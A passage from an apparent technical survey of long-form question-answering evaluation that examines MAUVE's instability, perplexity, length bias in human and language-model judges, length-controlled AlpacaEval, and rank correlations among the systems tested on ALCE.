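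The larger gap in the evidence is that none of the eight systems answered questions. All were versions of GPT-2 continuing web pages. The original paper leaves tasks with reference answers, such as summarization and translation, to future work. The follow-up, *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023), separates question answering from open-ended generation because the question limits what a system can sensibly write. It also explains that fluency, coherence and creativity are hard to define mathematically, so it aims for "human-like" text as a substitute.

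### ALCE's settings

ALCE still uses MAUVE on ASQA and ELI5. Gao and colleagues put the question before both the system's answer and the human answer. This resembles the original setup, where the human and machine texts began with the same words. They also cut the texts to 100 words because they found the scores unstable beyond that length on ELI5, where some human answers are extremely long.

ALCE has up to 1,000 questions per dataset, while the original MAUVE experiments used 5,000 texts. MAUVE is usually run with one cluster for every ten texts, which would give about 100 clusters on ALCE, each with about ten human answers. If a few answers move from one cluster to another, a bar of the histogram can change by a third or more.

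Gao and colleagues use MAUVE as a sanity check and require only that it be "high enough." They list the score's possible instability among their benchmark's limitations and give no threshold, which would be hard to choose. On ELI5, GPT-4 with five passages scored 38.4, while LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored 50.0. Few people would conclude that GPT-4 writes less fluently. Gao and colleagues attribute the low scores on ELI5 mainly to longer answers.

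### How much the score moves

Gao and colleagues ran most systems three times and report the standard deviation across runs, shown here in brackets. The reranking version writes four answers and keeps the one whose citations support it best.

| System | MAUVE on ASQA | MAUVE on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 69.8 (2.0) | 28.6 (17.9) |
| LLaMA-13B | 68.4 (6.4) | 50.0 (2.0) |
| LLaMA-13B with reranking | 60.9 (14.5) | 46.7 (2.9) |
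| Vicuna-13B | 82.6 (9.4) | 58.2 (25.1) |

Vicuna-13B's MAUVE score on ELI5 has a standard deviation of 25.1, so a single run could easily score near 35 or above 80. The eight-point gap between Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-13B therefore means very little. Exact-match recall on ASQA varied much less, with standard deviations between 0.4 and 3.9 for the same four systems.

This variation comes from the prompts as well as from MAUVE itself. Each run drew a new pair of example answers from a pool of four, and a small model may copy their style closely. Stronger models varied less, with ChatGPT's standard deviation at about 2 on both datasets. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 only once to save money, so it has no standard deviation.

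Even for ChatGPT, MAUVE depended on the prompt. On ASQA, ChatGPT scored 66.6 with two example answers in the prompt, as in the main experiments, 68.9 with one, and 74.5 with none. A shorter instruction lowered the score to 64.1. Exact-match recall changed by at most about two points in these tests. Replacing ChatGPT with GPT-4 raised MAUVE by only half a point, to 67.1. ChatGPT without examples therefore scored well above GPT-4 with them, more likely because the examples changed the style or length of the answers than because ChatGPT was more fluent.

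Huang and colleagues left MAUVE out of their main analysis in 2024, arguing that ALCE's own results show it isn't always reliable. Peng and colleagues still reported it in 2026.

### What MAUVE responds to

Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, asked why MAUVE agrees with human ratings as well as it does. They kept the clusters but replaced the area under the curve with older, simpler ways to compare histograms, including KL divergence. Two of these agreed with the human ratings slightly better than MAUVE did. When they instead kept the curve but replaced the clusters with estimates of how probable each whole text was, agreement fell. They concluded that MAUVE was "right for the wrong reasons" because its success comes from the clusters of embeddings and the curve adds little.

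They then examined which features of the text the clusters reflect. They used 2,500 human-written web articles as references, altered another 2,500 from the same collection, and measured how far apart the two sets were.

- Removing every "a", "an" and "the" hardly changed the result. Articles without any of these words still came out closer to the references than text by GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model.
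- Cutting each article to a third of its length had a larger effect than removing those words.
- Swapping the first halves of articles, so that each one changed subject in the middle, raised the distance somewhat.
- Removing all common function words, such as "that" and "so", or shuffling all the words, raised it a great deal.

The clusters reflect coherence and word order to some extent, but they can miss a fault that any reader would notice immediately. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that missing such faults may even help, since good language models rarely make grammatical mistakes and differ more in how coherent their text is. They add that it also makes the score easier to game.

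Kornhardt and colleagues measured the effect of smaller amounts of damage. They compared 5,000 human documents with 5,000 others and damaged a growing share of the words in the second set, either shuffling them or inserting a meaningless marker between words.

| Share of words affected | MAUVE, words shuffled | MAUVE, marker inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 1% | 0.970 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.953 | 0.789 |
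| 10% | 0.842 | 0.656 |
| 20% | 0.356 | 0.456 |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.198 |

A text with one word in twenty out of place is plainly broken, but the score falls by less than two points out of 100, which is smaller than ChatGPT's standard deviation in ALCE. The two sets in the first row are both undamaged human writing from the same source, but they score below 1 because chance alone makes the counts in 500 clusters differ a little.

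The location of the damage also matters. In 2023, Tianxing He and colleagues found that MAUVE hardly changes if the damage is at the beginning or in the middle of a text, and Kornhardt and colleagues found the same. This is because GPT-2 reads from left to right, and MAUVE's embedding is only GPT-2's state after the last word, which depends most on the words just before it. Kornhardt and colleagues measured this by replacing ten tokens in texts of up to 256 tokens and computing a simple distance between the sets of embeddings. The distance was 0.97 with no damage, 2.55 with damage at the beginning, 3.75 in the middle and 23.92 at the end.

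This can change which system looks better. The medium and large versions of ELF, a text generator, differed by 0.168 in MAUVE. After Kornhardt and colleagues removed the last eight tokens from every text, the gap shrank to 0.024. The cut left nearly all of the text intact, but it lowered the share of the large model's texts that ended with a period from 54.1% to 2.7%.

ALCE's cut at 100 words may cause a similar problem. Human answers on ELI5 that run past 100 words are cut off there, often in the middle of a sentence, while a system that writes 80 words usually finishes its last sentence. MAUVE could then count the different endings as a difference in fluency. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters on ALCE.

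### Sample size, clusters and the reply

MAUVE also depends on the number of texts and clusters. Kornhardt and colleagues took one model and one dataset and changed only these two numbers. With one cluster for every ten texts, the model's score kept falling as they added texts and had not settled at 5,000. With a fixed number of clusters, the score between two sets of human text rose towards 1 as the sets grew. If the first pattern holds for question answering, a score from ALCE's 1,000 answers will tend to be higher than a score from 5,000 answers by the same system.

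This seems to contradict the original paper, where Pillutla and colleagues found MAUVE robust to the choice of clusters. When they varied the number of clusters from 100 to 5,000, the rank correlation with the standard setting never fell below 0.99. But they were testing whether the order of the systems changed, and their systems ranged from very repetitive to quite good. The order can stay the same even if all the scores change. MAUVE scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of texts, the same clusters, the same embedding model and the same cut-off.

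In the follow-up paper, first released in December 2022, Pillutla and colleagues largely agree with Pimentel and colleagues about the curve. They tried a family of related divergences and other ways to summarize the curve, and found that the results "correlate perfectly". They found the choice of embedding crucial. Embeddings from most language models worked, and so did much simpler word embeddings, but methods that compared strings directly missed trends that a good score should show. They also tested two alternatives to clusters, one based on each text's nearest neighbours and one on a classifier trained to tell human from machine text. Both agreed with human judgments but were slightly worse at finding the best settings for a model, so Pillutla and colleagues recommend clusters.

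The follow-up also has a formula for the error, which helps explain the instability. For one close relative of MAUVE, with n texts of each kind and k clusters, the expected error is at most of the order of

√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k

The first two terms come from having too few texts per cluster, and the last from having too few clusters. With one cluster for every ten texts, k/n is always 0.1, so the first term stays at 0.32 whether n is 1,000 or 5,000, and adding texts hardly improves the guarantee. The formula leaves out constants, so 0.32 is not an estimate of the actual error, but the lack of improvement fits Kornhardt and colleagues' finding that the score doesn't settle.

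Averaging GPT-2's states over all the words, instead of using only the last state, would reduce the problem with endings, but Kornhardt and colleagues tried this and found another problem. With the marker inserted at 10% of the word boundaries, the score had already fallen to 0.06, so it no longer distinguished slightly damaged text from ruined text. They propose replacing MAUVE with SOL, which compares the states for all the words without clustering them. Their tests naturally concentrate on cases where MAUVE does badly, and SOL's published tests don't include question answering either.

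### Perplexity

An older way to score fluency is perplexity, which measures how well a fixed language model predicts a text. If the text has n tokens and the model gives each one the probability p, based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p)

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the perplexity is 4.6, the same as if each token had been one of 4.6 equally likely options. People usually take a low perplexity as a sign of fluent text. Unlike MAUVE, perplexity can be computed for a single answer and needs no reference answers.

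However, predictable text isn't always good text. Kornhardt and colleagues started with a set of human articles and replaced more and more of them with copies of one article. Perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, even though the final set was the same article repeated thousands of times. Perplexity also favors text from the model that does the scoring. When GPT-2 Large did the scoring, its own text got 7.5, while text from the larger and better GPT-2 XL got 8.5.

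Fluency can also be measured by how close a text's perplexity is to that of human text, instead of by how low it is. Pillutla and colleagues built a generator to fool this measure. It picks the first 15% of the tokens at random and then chooses the rest to bring the perplexity as close as possible to the human value. The resulting nonsense differs from human text in perplexity by only 0.05, compared with 1.5 for text from nucleus sampling, the method that people preferred. MAUVE gave the nonsense a score of 0.06 out of 1.

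Perplexity has another drawback for factual answers, because language models tend to give familiar statements higher probability. After "The US declared independence on July", most models probably give "4" a higher probability than "2", so the answer with the wrong date would seem more fluent. Rare names also raise perplexity, so an answer that correctly names a little-known mayor will usually have a higher perplexity than one that names a famous politician.

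### Ratings by people and language models

A more direct method is to ask for a rating, as Fan and colleagues did with crowdworkers. Researchers now often ask a language model instead. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, rated the fluency, coherence and relevance of long answers with G-Eval, which gives a language model a detailed prompt for each quality. They checked grammar separately with LanguageTool, a rule-based error checker. A language-model rating applies to a single answer and needs no reference, and the prompt can define fluency. However, these ratings are subject to the general biases of language-model judges.

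Jahan and colleagues studied which qualities predict the answer that people prefer. They collected 1.3 million human choices between two long answers, scored both answers in a sample of about 5,000 pairs on nine qualities, and fitted a simple statistical model to the differences in scores. Coherence and completeness had the most weight, and fluency had a moderate weight. Grammar had a negative weight, but the researchers suggest that the two answers in a pair may not differ in grammar. In that case, the weight is mostly noise and doesn't show that people prefer worse grammar.

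About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where users write the answers, so these results are mainly about human writing. Two answers by recent language models would probably differ even less in grammar and fluency.

### What a fluency score can still separate

Gao and colleagues' results already had this problem in 2023. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how helpful and informative three systems' answers were. On ASQA, the average ratings were all between 3.7 and 3.9, and the researchers found that nearly all the answers were fluent and on topic. But the MAUVE scores were 66.6 for ChatGPT, 77.0 for ChatGPT with reranking and 82.6 for Vicuna-13B. The raters weren't judging fluency as such, but their ratings were so close that the 16-point gap in MAUVE is hard to interpret as a difference in writing ability.

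When systems all write well, differences in their MAUVE scores mostly reflect style. ASQA's annotators all followed the same instructions, and a system can raise its score by adopting their phrasing without making its answers easier to read. A system that writes better than the annotators would score lower because its text differs from theirs.

Fluency scores are more useful when something has gone wrong with a model's writing. A small model may start to repeat itself, break off mid-sentence or, after training on a recall reward, turn its paragraphs into lists of dates. MAUVE should drop sharply in such cases, and a drop of 40 points is far larger than the choice of example answers would normally cause for a strong model. Some newer kinds of language model still have trouble with fluency. In Kornhardt and colleagues' main comparison, diffusion models, which draft a whole text and then revise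 it in steps, produced text with a perplexity between about 17 and 77, compared with 15 for real web text.

MAUVE can also detect repetition across answers, which ratings of single answers miss. If a system gives every answer the same opening, three-part structure and closing line, each answer may get top marks for fluency from a person or a language model, but the whole set will fall into a few clusters. Whether that counts against the system depends on its use, since a daily user will probably notice the repetition but someone who asks one question never will.

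## Length and its effect on the other scores

Correctness and fluency scores change with answer length, even when the answers are otherwise about equally good. Neither longer nor shorter answers are inherently better, so researchers compare their length with that of human answers. On ELI5, human answers average 131 words, according to Gao and colleagues, while ChatGPT with five passages averaged 92 and GPT-4 averaged 80. On ASQA, GPT-4 averaged 32 words, about half the length of the annotators' answers. The prompt asked for a "concise" answer, which partly explains why both models wrote less than people did.

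The average length doesn't show how much the answers vary. A system that answers half the questions in 10 words and the other half in 120 averages 65, the same as the ASQA annotators, though none of its answers is near that length. Some papers count tokens instead of words, which usually gives a higher number for the same answer. Krishna and colleagues give the average length of their ELI5 answers as 187 words in one place and 187 tokens in another.

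### Recall, fluency and extra text

Adding text to the end of an answer cannot lower its exact-match recall, because the short answers it already contained are still there. Claim recall should not fall either, because a text that implies a claim still implies it when more text is added. But in practice, the entailment model's output may change when the answer gets longer.

The ASQA results of Stelmakh and colleagues show how much a system can gain from length. The table compares a retrieved passage, copied whole, with the answers T5 wrote after reading one passage. The last three rows give the percentage of points each won in the judges' blind comparisons.

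| | T5, one passage | Copied passage |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 63 | 197 |
| Exact-match recall | 33.6 | 45.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.3 | 30.5 |
| Comprehensiveness (judges) | 36.7 | 44.4 |
| Fluency (judges) | 38.9 | 42.2 |
| Overall preference (judges) | 41.1 | 37.8 |

The copied passage is three times as long and leads by 11.4 points on exact-match recall. The judges also found it more comprehensive and slightly more fluent, but they liked it no better overall. The 3.3-point difference in overall preference is one and a half wins out of 45 comparisons, so it is fair to call the result a draw. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the passage's lead in recall to its length, since exact-match recall ignores conciseness.

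A good ASQA answer doesn't need to be that long. When T5 was given the material the annotators had worked from, its answers averaged 83 words and scored 88.7 on exact-match recall.

Length can also lower MAUVE. In ALCE, copying the top passage as the answer scored 20.8 on MAUVE, while copying just its first two sentences scored 67.2, about the same as ChatGPT. Gao and colleagues attribute the low score to the passage's unnatural length, but the way it ends may also contribute. MAUVE depends heavily on the last few words of a text, and many of ALCE's passages stop mid-sentence because they are blocks of 100 words. The two-sentence version is shorter but also ends with a complete sentence.

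Factual precision also tends to fall as answers get longer, which is why F1@K adds a target number of facts.

### When extra words raise ROUGE-L

Extra words raise ROUGE-L only if the share of them that extend the match is more than half the current score, and a short calculation shows why. The score is 2L / (n + m), for L matched words, n words in the answer and m in the reference. Suppose a system adds a words to its answer, and g of them extend the longest common subsequence. The score rises if

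2(L + g) / (n + a + m) > 2L / (n + m)

Multiplying both sides by the two denominators and cancelling what they share leaves g(n + m) > aL, which is the same as

g / a > L / (n + m) = F1 / 2

Krishna and colleagues' ELI5 system scored 0.24, so adding words would raise its score only if more than 12 in every 100 extended the match. The best ordinary T5 system on ASQA scored 0.43, so more than 21.5 in every 100 added words would have to extend the match, and a smaller share would lower the score.

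The table applies this to two invented answers with about the same scores as those systems. Each gets 50 more words, seven of which extend the match.

| | Answer (n) | Reference (m) | Matched (L) | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5-like | 90 | 110 | 24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ASQA-like | 75 | 65 | 30 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Seven in 50 is 14 in 100, which is enough for the first answer and too few for the second.

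The gains also run out, because an answer can't match more words than the reference has. Even if the 197-word passage contained a 65-word reference in full and in order, its F1 would be only 2 × 65 / (197 + 65) = 0.50.

Krishna and colleagues measured how length affects the other scores on ELI5 by cutting each of their system's answers to a fixed fraction of its length. To separate length from content, they also repeated each shortened answer until it was as long as the original.

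| Tokens kept | ROUGE-L, shortened | ROUGE-L, shortened and repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 56 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 149 | 24.2 | 24.3 |
| 187 (all) | 24.4 | 24.4 |

The score keeps rising with length, but more and more slowly. The last 38 tokens add only 0.2 points. If we treat the averages as one typical answer, about 13 in every 100 of those tokens extended the match, just above the 12 that the condition requires. Repetition hardly helps. The first tenth of an answer, repeated ten times, scores 18.2, compared with 24.4 for a full answer of the same length. Longer answers therefore score higher mainly because they contain new words.

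Length probably also helped this system top the leaderboard. Although Krishna and colleagues could not access the rival systems' answers, a similar public model wrote only 59 words on average. But this system's answers still scored 22.2 when cut to 56 tokens, above the 18.5 of BART + DPR, so length accounts for only part of the lead.

In 2025, Xian and Fan found instead that ROUGE-L fell as answers got longer. They sorted seven language models' answers to questions from ASQA and two other datasets into five equal groups by length. They suggest that the longer answers contained redundant or less relevant text.

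The condition above explains much of the difference. ASQA references are short and scores there are fairly high, so an added word needs a better chance of matching to raise the score, and fewer reference words are left to match. The experiments also differ in design. Krishna and colleagues shortened the same answers, while Xian and Fan compared answers from different models, and the models that wrote longer answers may have matched the references poorly for reasons other than length.

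ANTIQUE, one of Xian and Fan's datasets, fits this pattern less well. Its open questions come from Yahoo! Answers and resemble ELI5's, so the bar should be low. The most likely explanation is that chat models write so much more than a short forum answer that they run out of its words to match, but Xian and Fan don't test this.

### Do people and language models prefer longer answers?

One way to predict which of two answers people will prefer is to pick the longer one. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested this rule on 129 pairs of answers to Reddit questions. Experts in seven fields had compared the answers in each pair, and the rule matched their choice 68% of the time.

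| Method | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| ROUGE | 58% |
| BLEURT, a model trained to compare an answer with a reference | 62% |
| Best metric without training on preferences | 63% |
| Longformer, trained on human preferences | 67% |
| Pick the longer answer | 68% |
| GPT-3, trained on human preferences | 69% |
| One expert compared with another | 80% |

With only 129 pairs, the 68% could easily be off by eight points either way, so the rule does about as well as both trained models and perhaps as well as the best of the others. A metric that agrees with people no more often than the rule does may be measuring little besides length, so the rule is a useful baseline for any new score.

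The rule does worse on other data. On 1,923 pairs of answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI system that writes from web pages, it agreed with crowdworkers 57% of the time, more often than any metric not trained on preferences. On pairs of machine answers from Krishna and colleagues' study, its agreement was 48%, no better than chance. When crowdworkers compared WebGPT's answers with human ones for coherence, they chose the shorter answer 62% of the time.

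The 68% also does not mean that experts like length for its own sake. In the comparison with GPT-3, the human history answers averaged 356 words, far longer than the model's, and the historians preferred them about three-quarters of the time. They may have been judging the knowledge in those answers, which took many words to explain.

Language-model judges have the same tendency, often more strongly. Xian and Fan compared judges' scores with people's across their five length groups. On ANTIQUE, scores rose with length, more steeply for the judges than for people. On ASQA and WikiEval, a set of questions about Wikipedia pages, Claude 3.5 gave longer answers higher scores. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 gave about the same average score at every length, but gave far fewer low scores to long answers.

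The paper's introduction says that the judges show no significant length bias, but its conclusion says that they tend to favor longer answers. The results by length support the conclusion, though the bias mostly keeps long answers from getting bad scores. That could still matter a great deal on ASQA, where a long answer can be fluent and detailed but wrong.

A judge's preference for longer responses is harder to call an error when people share it. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares systems that hold spoken conversations, reports a length bias of 17.3% for language-model judges and 12.9% for people, so most of the judges' bias also appears in human choices. Comparisons that people call a tie are more revealing. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, when the judge picked a side in such a comparison, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba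 to 79.4% in Spanish.

Length bias also varies between judges. GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses 11.3 points more than people did and LLaMA-3.3-70B 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favored them slightly less than people did. Leaving out the three least valid judges raised the average bias from 4.7 to 6.5 points, so choosing a more competent judge doesn't necessarily reduce the bias.

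*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two kinds of response pairs to test whether a judge favors length or content. In one kind, the researchers expand a response, and a judge that judges by quality should prefer the original. In the other, they cut a response short, so the longer version is more complete and the judge should choose it. A judge that simply favors length will choose the longer text both times. The design is good, but only 25 of the 375 pairs are of the second kind.

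### Ways to control for length

The easiest remedy is to report length beside the other scores and let readers interpret them. In ALCE, Vicuna-13B read either full passages or summaries of passages before answering ELI5 questions.

| | Full passages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 69.6 | 33.0 |
| MAUVE | 58.2 | 22.4 |
| Claim recall | 10.0 | 4.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 19.1 | 9.3 |

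The first row shows that the model wrote half as much, which could explain why its answers scored lower on fluency, correctness and similarity to the references. But the summaries also changed what the model had to work with, and length alone can't separate the two causes.

On ELI5, GPT-4's claim recall rose from 14.2 to 18.3 (29%) when it received 20 passages instead of five, while its answers grew from 80 to 97 words (22%). The extra passages may have improved the answers, or GPT-4 may have covered more claims mainly by writing more.

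#### Word budgets

A fixed word budget can reduce the effect of length on scores. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judges compare the summaries. When the models chose their own length, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When each summary had to be 10% as long as its article, give or take a tenth, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%, and the winner was only about one word longer on average.

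Models are bad at keeping to a length limit. Only 60% of first drafts from GPT-OSS-120b and 7% of those from GLM-4.5-Air were within the limits. A program counted the words and sent each failed draft back with the count, the target and the difference, up to 100 times. Four of the 800 summaries still missed the target. This correction loop takes a lot of computing, and the scores then measure the model and the loop together, not the model alone.

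When the summaries were the same length, judges had less to tell them apart and often chose by position. With ties not allowed, swapping the order of two summaries changed which one the judge chose in up to 53% of comparisons. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show whether verdicts on summaries of equal length were closer to readers' preferences.

A fixed word budget also suits long answers poorly because questions differ in how much explanation they need. An ASQA question may have two readings or six, and 65 words is generous for two but tight for six. Some ELI5 questions also need far more explanation than others.

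#### Truncation

Truncation is simpler, since a program cuts the answers after the system has written them. ALCE cuts answers to 100 words before computing MAUVE. For language-model judges, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends either telling the judge to penalize unnecessary length or cutting both responses to the length of the shorter one plus 20%.

Truncation, the second option, can remove the information the question asked for. Suppose one system answers "When did the US break away from England?" with a 15-word answer that gives both dates, and another writes, "Congress voted to separate on July 2, 1776, and the Treaty of Paris made the break official on September 3, 1783." The limit is 15 × 1.2 = 18 words, so the second answer is cut after "official on". It loses the second date, and its exact-match recall drops from 1 to 0.5. Truncation is safest for style scores,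 where the lost words matter least, but it still changes how the texts end.

#### Regression

A statistical correction adjusts the judge's verdicts and leaves the answers unchanged. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) applies one to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's response to each instruction with a baseline response, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its response.

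This win rate was easy to inflate. The table shows the results when Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise or as detailed as possible.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | Ordinary | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

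GPT-4 Turbo beat its own standard responses 64.3% of the time just by writing more. The correction starts with a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the probability of a win from several factors:

P(win) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction)

The "model" term measures how good the model is relative to the baseline, and the "instruction" term measures how hard the instruction is. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so the hundredth extra sentence has much less effect than the first. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, the program sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. This gives an estimate of the win rate if both responses had been equally long.

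Suppose the model term is −0.5, φ is 0.8, the response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline, and the instruction term is zero. With the length term, the probability of a win is logistic(−0.5 + 0.8 × 0.76) = 0.53. Without it, the probability is logistic(−0.5) = 0.38, so removing the length term changes the model's result from slightly better than the baseline to clearly worse.

The correction moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short responses, up 20 places on the real leaderboard. Across 38 models, it also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, the website where people compare chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98. This gain was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The correction reduces the effect of length but does not remove it, as the Claude 2.1 rows show.

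Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own score. They cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline. The regression attributed the very poor results to short length and predicted a much better model at equal length, so the win rate rose from 3.7 to 25.9. A penalty that keeps φ small reduced this to 12.2, still about three times the ordinary win rate. A rival method, which averages separate win rates for longer and shorter responses, was much easier to game, with a gain of 40.8 points.

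*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) argues that the method needs both long and short responses from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model always writes 40 words and the baseline always writes 65, the data don't show how the model would do at 65, so the estimate depends on the shape of the formula. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter and longer answers, which means running the test several times.

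The length-controlled win rate is still in use, for example in *SP^2DPO* (2026), which tests a way of training models on human preferences. *Play Favorites* (2025) adds length to a regression that measures how much judges favor their own responses, to check whether this bias is really a preference for longer text. Judges' scores rose with length, but the estimates of self-preference hardly changed.

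Dubois and colleagues tested their correction only on AlpacaEval, whose instructions are fairly simple. The correction also assumes that people want a comparison at equal length, which is often doubtful for long answers. If a system gives both dates for American independence in some answers and only one in others, the complete answers will usually be longer and win more often. The regression doesn't separate the effect of the second date from the effect of length, so it removes some of the credit for including that date.

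## How the scores relate, and what changes between ASQA and ELI5

In ALCE, Gao and colleagues tested the same 13 systems on ASQA and ELI5 and reported correctness, fluency (measured by MAUVE) and length for each. The three scores rank the systems quite differently, so reporting only correctness or only fluency would leave out information. The rankings on one dataset also poorly predict those on the other.

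### The 13 systems in ALCE

Seven of the systems use ChatGPT. The basic version reads five retrieved passages and writes an answer. The reranked version writes four answers and keeps the one with the best citations. Two versions read ten passages shortened to summaries or extracts, and a third can also request the full text of a few. Another searches as it writes. The last answers from memory, and a program adds the citations afterwards. The other six systems, two with GPT-4 and four with open models, read full passages.

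| System | ASQA recall | ASQA MAUVE | ASQA words | ELI5 claim recall | ELI5 MAUVE | ELI5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 40.4 | 66.6 | 40.0 | 12.0 | 57.2 | 91.5 |
| ChatGPT, reranked | 40.2 | 77.0 | 40.8 | 11.4 | 56.1 | 103.4 |
| ChatGPT, 10 summaries | 43.3 | 70.0 | 49.8 | 12.5 | 40.3 | 90.0 |
| ChatGPT, 10 extracts | 41.4 | 69.8 | 43.0 | 14.3 | 62.9 | 100.0 |
| ChatGPT, full text on request | 39.1 | 69.0 | 34.0 | 13.3 | 68.0 | 99.8 |
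| ChatGPT, searching as it writes | 32.4 | 58.7 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 49.7 | 103.0 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 38.3 | 52.7 | 61.1 | 18.6 | 32.6 | 108.3 |
| GPT-4, 5 passages | 41.3 | 67.1 | 31.8 | 14.2 | 38.4 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 44.4 | 64.9 | 34.3 | 18.3 | 41.5 | 97.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 26.9 | 68.4 | 67.1 | 3.9 | 50.0 | 63.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 31.9 | 82.6 | 39.1 | 10.0 | 58.2 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 35.2 | 72.4 | 38.0 | 13.4 | 34.7 | 88.3 |
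| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 41.5 | 88.3 | 52.9 | 12.8 | 38.6 | 110.8 |

The version with full text on request starts from summaries on ASQA and extracts on ELI5, so the system differs slightly between the two datasets.

On ASQA, GPT-4 with 20 passages has the highest recall, 44.4, with 34 words per answer. LLaMA-13B has the lowest, 26.9, with 67 words per answer. Extra text makes a match more likely, but the two models differ so much in ability that LLaMA-13B's longer answers still contain far fewer of the expected facts. On ELI5, LLaMA-13B again has the lowest correctness, but its answers are the shortest.

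Gao and colleagues don't report how the scores relate to one another, so the correlations below are new calculations from their averages. To get a rank correlation, we rank the n systems on each of two scores, take the difference d between each system's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

On ASQA, Vicuna-13B ranks 2nd on MAUVE and 12th on recall, while GPT-4 with 20 passages ranks 11th on MAUVE and 1st on recall, so each has a squared rank difference of 100. The squared differences for all 13 systems add up to 344, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − (6 × 344)/2,184 = 0.05. The ELI5 figures include a small adjustment because two systems tie on claim recall.

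| Rank correlation between | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE and correctness | 0.05 | −0.42 |
| Length and correctness | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Length and MAUVE | 0.23 | −0.10 |

By the same formula, the correlation between a system's rank on ASQA and its rank on ELI5 is 0.38 for correctness, 0.19 for MAUVE and 0.13 for length. LLaMA-2-Chat 70B, for example, has the highest MAUVE on ASQA but the tenth highest on ELI5.

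### How much 13 systems can show

Even if two scores were unrelated, their rank correlation over 13 systems would typically be about 0.29 away from zero, and about one time in 20 it would be above 0.56 or below −0.56. All nine correlations above are between those two values.

The 13 systems are also not independent, because seven of them use ChatGPT and its characteristics therefore count seven times. A single system can change the result substantially. Removing the ChatGPT version that reads no passages changes the correlation between MAUVE and correctness on ELI5 from −0.42 to −0.26. If Vicuna-13B's unstable MAUVE score on ELI5 had been one standard deviation (25.1 points) lower, the correlation over all 13 systems would have been −0.20.

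We therefore can't conclude from ALCE that more correct answers tend to be less fluent on ELI5. The results show only that neither score could replace the other for these systems.

### The same comparison on later systems

Other researchers have used ALCE's scores to evaluate later models. Huang and colleagues, in their 2024 work on grounded citations, gave five passages to each of 13 models, including ChatGPT and several versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and reported all three scores on both datasets. Peng and colleagues (2026) reported correctness and MAUVE, but not length, for 11 systems on both datasets. The scores for two of these systems, ChatGPT and GPT-4, are taken from ALCE. The correlations in the table are again calculated from the averages in each paper.

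| Rank correlation between | Gao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE and correctness, ASQA | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| MAUVE and correctness, ELI5 | −0.42 | −0.68 | 0.40 |
| Correctness on ASQA and on ELI5 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| MAUVE on ASQA and on ELI5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Correctness scores on ASQA and ELI5 are moderately correlated in all three papers. MAUVE and correctness are weakly correlated on ASQA. On ELI5, their correlation ranges from −0.68 to 0.40, depending on which systems are compared.

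The −0.68 correlation comes almost entirely from a difference between two kinds of model. Five of Huang and colleagues' 13 models are base models, which continue text and have had no training to follow instructions. On ELI5, all five have higher MAUVE scores (53 to 64, against 29 to 45) and lower claim recall (4.5 to 10.4, against 11.1 to 14.3) than the eight models trained to follow instructions. Among those eight alone, the correlation is 0.36. Base models probably score higher on MAUVE because they write like the web pages they learned from, and so more like Reddit users, while instruction-trained models have a style of their own.

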